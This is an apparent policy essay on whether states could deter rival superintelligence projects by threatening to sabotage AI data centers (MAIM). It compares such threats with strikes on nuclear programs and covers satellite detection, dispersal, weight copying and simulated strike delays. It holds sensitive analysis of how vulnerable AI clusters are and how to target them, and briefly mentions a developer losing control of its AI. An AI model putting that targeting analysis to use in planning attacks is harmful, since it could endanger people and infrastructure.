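Their best-known argument is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the company Scale AI. The paper predicts that no great power would let a rival be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks. It also predicts that the threat of sabotage could keep all of them from racing to build it. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD) that is supposed to keep nuclear powers from attacking each other.

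### Why rivals might sabotage a cluster

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and answers its critics. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else and might find a way to defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. An American promise to use it peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. The danger would be greatest during what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, when AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors, because a small lead could then quickly become a decisive one. The developer might also lose control of the resulting AI, which would threaten its allies too.

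They think sabotage is feasible because advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that most AI companies have lax security and that the supply of the best chips is fragile. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take a long time and set back its research.

Hendrycks and Khoja call such sabotage preemption because they expect states to see a rival's superintelligence as an imminent threat. Most of it would be preventive under the definitions used for the nuclear cases, since the rival would still be developing the system.

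Their advice on protection is the opposite of what Iraq and Iran did. They want states to discuss which projects they would not tolerate, agree on inspections, and avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney argues that someone who wants MAIM to succeed should therefore favor building data centers in remote places, away from important military and civilian sites, so that sabotage kills fewer people and is less likely to start a war. They should also stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what a project is doing and have less need to use missiles.

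States would therefore have to leave some of their most valuable facilities exposed on purpose. North Korea came close to this when it froze Yongbyon in 1994 and let inspectors stay there, but it could still retaliate with artillery near Seoul. A state that could not retaliate would find this much harder to do.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

In nuclear deterrence, an attack is easy to recognize, and enough weapons would survive it to make a devastating reply very likely. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI sabotage lacks this clarity because progress is gradual, rivals may not be able to see it, and nobody knows how well an attack would work.

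Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are the wrong tests for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that MAIM would not depend on retaliation, because states would disable any project that looked dangerous, and that the risk of an attack could deter a developer even if nobody could tell who carried it out. They say the better comparison is with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

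That comparison is fairer, but it gives their case little support. The threat of attack did not stop Iran from enriching uranium, and by American estimates the strikes of June 2025 delayed its nuclear program by less than a year.

Another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the think tank RAND, is that a state that gives up a project ends up about as badly off as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose success would be worth 100 units to a state, trying would cost 20, and rivals had a 70 percent chance of stopping the project. The attempt would still have an expected value of 0.3 × 100 − 20, or 10 units. To deter the state, the rivals would need to have more than an 80 percent chance of stopping the project, or to threaten a punishment beyond its loss. Saddam Hussein, for example, started again after losing a reactor in 1981.

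*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, compares MAIM with standard conditions for deterrence, such as a clear red line and a credible threat of punishment. It concludes that MAIM does not meet them in its current form. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even against a state that keeps racing, because the state would have to spend money on protection and rivals could push it toward less alarming methods by reserving their worst threats for the riskiest ones.

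### Where the line would be

Rivals can at least measure parts of a nuclear program. Inspectors could determine how much enriched uranium Iran had, and physicists could calculate how many bombs it would make, but governments still disagreed about when to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as the red line for AI. Wildeford and Delaney object that a country could approach it in small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion might last only days or weeks, too short for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that a threat can work without a precise line. For example, nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly which attacks would bring a nuclear response. Delaney similarly notes that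 Russia is deterred from sending aircraft into NATO countries even though no one has specified which incursions would get them shot down.

A blackout or a stray aircraft is easy to recognize once it happens, but a research method used inside a foreign company's computers is not. Rivals could therefore be unsure how far a project had gone as well as where the red line was. In Bas and Coe's model, uncertainty about a program's progress leads to mistaken wars.

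Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into steps, using China as the possible attacker and the United States as the leader in AI, and gives his own probability for each.

| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
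| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |
| All three | About 25% |

The probabilities are one researcher's judgment. The nuclear record is relevant mainly to the second and third, because those depend on whether a government would attack a country that can hit back.

### What satellites can and cannot see

The research group Epoch AI estimates how much computing a site can do from the number and size of its cooling units in satellite images. Modern AI chips give off so much heat that most large sites have rows of these units outside or on the roof. "It's hard to hide the massive chillers," according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

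In November 2026, Cottier and Bye applied this method to a large site in Inner Mongolia in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They set aside one group of buildings that had few cooling towers, and inferred from water vapor and moving fans that three others were running. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the buildings held 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on the performance of Nvidia's H100 chip, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the estimate for Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee.

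The table compares the power of nuclear sites and data centers. The Horinger figure comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and the Colossus 2 figure comes from Epoch AI's list of large sites. Both figures cover only computing equipment, which turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat.

| Facility | Power or heat, megawatts |
|---|---|
| Centrifuge plant making one bomb's worth of uranium a year | 0.2 |
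| Al-Kibar reactor | About 25 |
| Huawei Horinger, August 2026 | 170 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 |

Syria hid a 25-megawatt reactor for years. A data center with the same heat output would hold about 12,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger's efficiency or 29,000 at Colossus 2's. That is 1 to 3 percent of Colossus 2's total. A state could therefore hide a small cluster, but probably not one that matched the largest. It would also have to hide the construction. Horinger's first AI building opened 20 months after land clearing began, and satellites photographed the work.

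Many smaller sites could still escape notice. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss, and so are some Amazon buildings without obvious outdoor cooling fans. Ten 100-megawatt sites with chips as efficient as Colossus 2's would together have slightly more computing capacity than Colossus 2.

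Satellite images also cannot show what a cluster is doing. Al-Kibar's layout revealed that it was a reactor, but a cluster training a dangerous model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. The name of the company renting a cluster is often secret too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests using images as one of several ways to verify future AI agreements. Images could help count buildings, but someone would have to inspect the computers to learn what ran on them.

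In 1991 American planners spared Iraq's Furat centrifuge factory because they took it for an ordinary industrial plant. A data center is an ordinary industrial plant, so its owner can hide a military use without disguising the building. But the Gulf attacks showed that some attackers will strike data centers regardless of what the computers are used for.

### What a strike would leave behind

A cluster depends on outside power and cooling even more than Natanz did. A raid that cut them off would stop the work, but chips usually survive a sudden loss of power, while fast-spinning centrifuges may not. So the delay would last as long as the repairs, which can be slow. Amazon's cloud region in Bahrain was still offline more than six months after the first attack.

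Destroyed chips are expensive to replace. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. Iran had to build its own centrifuges, but most AI developers buy chips from a few suppliers, so they could replace a destroyed cluster as long as the chip factories kept running and someone would sell to them. China is in a weaker position because American export controls limit what it can buy, although Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger had used only about 11 percent of the stock of Huawei's main AI chip by August.

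Computing capacity is also less concentrated than Iran's enrichment was. Most of the centrifuges Iran lost in June 2025 were at Natanz. The largest of the 96 sites on Epoch AI's list has about 7 percent of the list's combined power capacity, and the five largest have about 26 percent. A single company may depend on far fewer sites, so an attacker could interrupt one company's project more easily than a country's.

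The trained model is the hardest part to destroy because, unlike uranium, it can be copied. Its owner can store its weights, the numbers learned in training, in other places in advance. An attack on a cluster after training ends would reduce how many copies of the model the owner could run and how much research the owner could do next, but it would not remove the model. Developers also save partly trained versions during training, so even if an attack came before training ended, they might lose little of the work already done if they kept a copy elsewhere.

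Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model's weights if it wanted to, which would give it less reason to bomb a cluster. A commenter on their article argues that theft is itself a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. Delaney notes that China might still fall behind with the same model because it has fewer chips for running it.

### Training across several sites

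Dispersing an AI cluster means spreading its chips, and possibly a single training run, over many sites. During training, thousands of chips each do part of the work and must repeatedly combine their results. This is easiest when the chips are close together. Developers who split a run between distant sites need very fast connections or methods that combine results less often, which can make training less efficient.

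Wildeford and Delaney think advances in these methods could make AI harder to disrupt by attacking specific sites. Delaney thinks the United States might keep developing AI during a conflict by using distributed training or hardened underground halls. But he says that computing is now very centralized and that changing this would take a lot of time and money, which might let China catch up.

Dispersal protects AI less well than it protects a nuclear program, even if the sites can replace each other. Suppose an attacker has an 80 percent chance of destroying each of five equal sites. On average, one survives. If the sites are enrichment plants, the survivor can keep making bomb material, and a few bombs may be all the country needs, since a small nuclear arsenal can deter a much larger one. If they are clusters, the developer has a fifth of its computing left and may fall behind a rival that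 has lost nothing, which matters because the value of AI capability depends partly on being ahead.

If the training run needs all five sites at once, destroying any one of them would interrupt it until the developer reorganizes the work. Dispersed clusters may also depend on the same few chip factories, much as Iran's enrichment plants depended on Isfahan.

If a country spreads its clusters abroad, an attack on one of them would involve a third country. The fifth-largest site on Epoch AI's list by power, for example, is in Malaysia.

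### How long a strike would delay AI

One simulation estimates how long strikes would keep the United States or China from developing superintelligence. It forecasts how fast each country will add chips. It assumes that training will require a certain amount of computing power, that software improves faster when researchers have more computing power, and that the country under attack keeps rebuilding on its original schedule. Investors might refuse to pay for that rebuilding.

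| What the attacker destroys | Simulated effect |
|---|---|
| 50 to 90 percent of existing computing, once | Very little delay |
| Advanced chip factories | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only from an early attack |
| Both | Little extra delay at the peak, but later attacks still work |
| Both, plus 90 percent of new computing every month | Much longer delay |

The simulated strikes caused delays of roughly one to five years, and no more than three when they came in the last year before superintelligence. A serious attack would involve several dozen targets. In the simulation, a government can respond by giving the leading developer 90 percent of the country's surviving computing power, which nearly cancels the effect of attacking clusters and factories together. If the attacker hits only the factories, the leading developer can end up with more computing power than it would have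 had without the attack.

The delay caused by one strike on clusters shrinks as the country keeps adding chips. Suppose a country's computing doubles every *d* months and an attacker destroys a share *f* of it, but the country keeps adding chips at the pace it had planned. The country is then *t* − *d* × log₂(2^(*t*/*d*) − *f*) months behind its old schedule *t* months after the strike. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months. A country's total may grow more slowly, so the last column of the table assumes twelve.

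| Months since the strike | Half destroyed, doubling every 7 months | 90% destroyed, doubling every 7 months | 90% destroyed, doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 months behind | 23 months behind | 40 months behind |
| 12 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 24 | Less than 1 | 1 | 4 |

The setback to research would be somewhat longer, because the developer would also lose the computing it could have done in the meantime. The country would stay behind if it could not get new chips, which is why attacks on factories have a larger effect in the simulation. Neither calculation covers a rival destroying other targets, such as the power grid, or cyberattacks that make developers distrust their own models.

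Even a short delay might be worth a lot to a rival close behind, but it would be worth less to one that was years behind, unless that rival could use the time to negotiate.

### Who would attack whom

Osirak and al-Kibar are poor precedents for an attack by the United States or China on the other's AI clusters, because Israel attacked countries that had no nuclear weapons and could do little in return. Kahuta and Yongbyon are closer, because the likely attacker thought it could destroy the site but feared what would follow. The Soviet Union's decision not to strike China's nuclear sites in 1969 is also a closer precedent.

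Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear strategy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they expect a missile strike on a data center to be more dangerous still. Suppose a strike on American clusters would gain China half a year, and China values a year's delay at 100 units, ten times the figure in the nuclear examples. The strike would then be worth 50 units to China. If a nuclear war would do China 5,000 units of harm, a 1 percent chance of causing one would cancel that gain. If China feared losing its independence and valued a year's delay at 1,000 units, it could accept a risk of up to 10 percent. MAIM's supporters are in effect assuming a value closer to 1,000 than to 100.

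Pakistan made sure India knew it would bomb Trombay if India hit Kahuta. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the United States has not made a comparable commitment about AI. The paper calls for one, with a detailed and largely classified plan for the government and a shorter, vaguer public statement to influence rivals. The responses the paper mentions, such as sanctions and diplomatic consequences, are much weaker than Pakistan's threat.

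China would also have practical reasons to hold back. The simulation results suggest that a Chinese attack on American AI would be almost infeasible, because China would have to hit many more targets, farther from home, than the United States would in China. China also relies on imported Nvidia chips, so attacking the supply chain would hurt its own developers.

Russia may have more reason to attack than China. Delaney notes that Russia cannot compete in AI otherwise, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a state in that position might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's models. Russia would also have little AI of its own to lose. Pakistan could threaten an Indian reactor in return, but the United States would have to respond to a Russian attack by hitting something other than clusters, which might look like a larger escalation.

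Osirak would be a closer precedent if a great power attacked a cluster in a country without nuclear weapons or a firm promise of protection.

Private ownership makes all this harder to manage. States owned the nuclear programs that rivals bombed, so a threat reached the people who could stop the work. Amazon, SpaceX, Oracle and Microsoft own the four largest sites on Epoch AI's list, and they chose the locations for business reasons. Delaney generally treats the United States as one decision-maker, but accepts that companies now make many of the key decisions. He expects the government to become more involved once attacks begin. Until then, a rival could mistake a company's expansion for government policy, and Washington might not know enough about the project to correct the mistake.

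### Which nuclear findings carry over

Fear of retaliation protected exposed nuclear plants better than concrete did, and this probably also applies to AI clusters in the United States and China. Deterrence would do little to protect clusters in countries that can neither retaliate nor rely on an ally to retaliate for them. It is also uncertain whether leaders would come to see a rival's AI progress as worse than the risk of war. They did not reach that judgment about Kahuta or Yongbyon.

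Burying an AI cluster would give it only part of the protection that rock gave Fordow against Israel. The Soviet Union cooled reactors inside a mountain with river water, so burying a large cluster is possible, but the owner would need similar cooling, and power lines and equipment would remain at the surface. It would be easier to bury backup copies of the weights and a small number of chips. That would protect the model but not the large-scale computing its owner needs to stay ahead.

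Kreps and Fuhrmann found that attacks worked best long before a country was close to a weapon, when they were hardest to justify. The simulation suggests the same problem for AI, because attacks on chip factories cause the longest delay while few chips are installed, but by the time a model is clearly dangerous, its owner may already have most of the chips it needs.

Fordow's depth probably delayed an American attack because the United States first had to develop a bomb that could reach it. Rivals would need no new weapon to attack an exposed cluster, so any delay is more likely to come from fear of war or doubt about what the AI can do. They would probably try sabotage first, as Israel did with Osirak, especially since cyberattacks are, in Delaney's view, already normal between states. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other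 sabotage, MAIM would depend on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Natanz gives this some support, as Israel and the United States bombed it after sabotage failed to stop Iran. But the sabotage of 2020 also led Iran to dig at Pickaxe Mountain, which nobody is reported to have bombed.

Israel bombed two reactors just before they could start, partly to avoid spreading radioactive material. Clusters pose no such danger, so an attacker would not have that reason to hurry. But a trained model can be copied, so an attack can stop it from existing only before training is finished. An attacker who believed that one training run would be decisive might therefore rush to strike during it, and the owner would have an incentive to hide when it began.

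Secrecy is probably more dangerous for AI than it was for nuclear programs, because the most important evidence is inside the computers. Inspections could reduce the danger, but they might give rivals a chance to steal the model, so developers would have a strong reason to refuse them.

There is little evidence that burying a nuclear site invited an attack, but hardening an AI cluster could invite one if governments followed the advice of Hendrycks and Khoja. They write that if a state hardened its AI project while rejecting talks and transparency, rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. The Gulf attacks gave every data center owner an innocent reason to add concrete or interceptors, so hardening by itself should be weak evidence of such intentions. Refusing talks is better evidence, though a state might also refuse them for fear of revealing targets.

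Fuhrmann argues that an unarmed nuclear program deters attack better if its owner also shows restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a speculative way for an AI power to show restraint, by making its own AI systems or weapons lock or destroy themselves if it attacks first. The AI power could evade this by training a new system without the mechanism. Detecting the new system could also trigger the mechanism in the old ones, but only if outsiders could find out that the new system existed.
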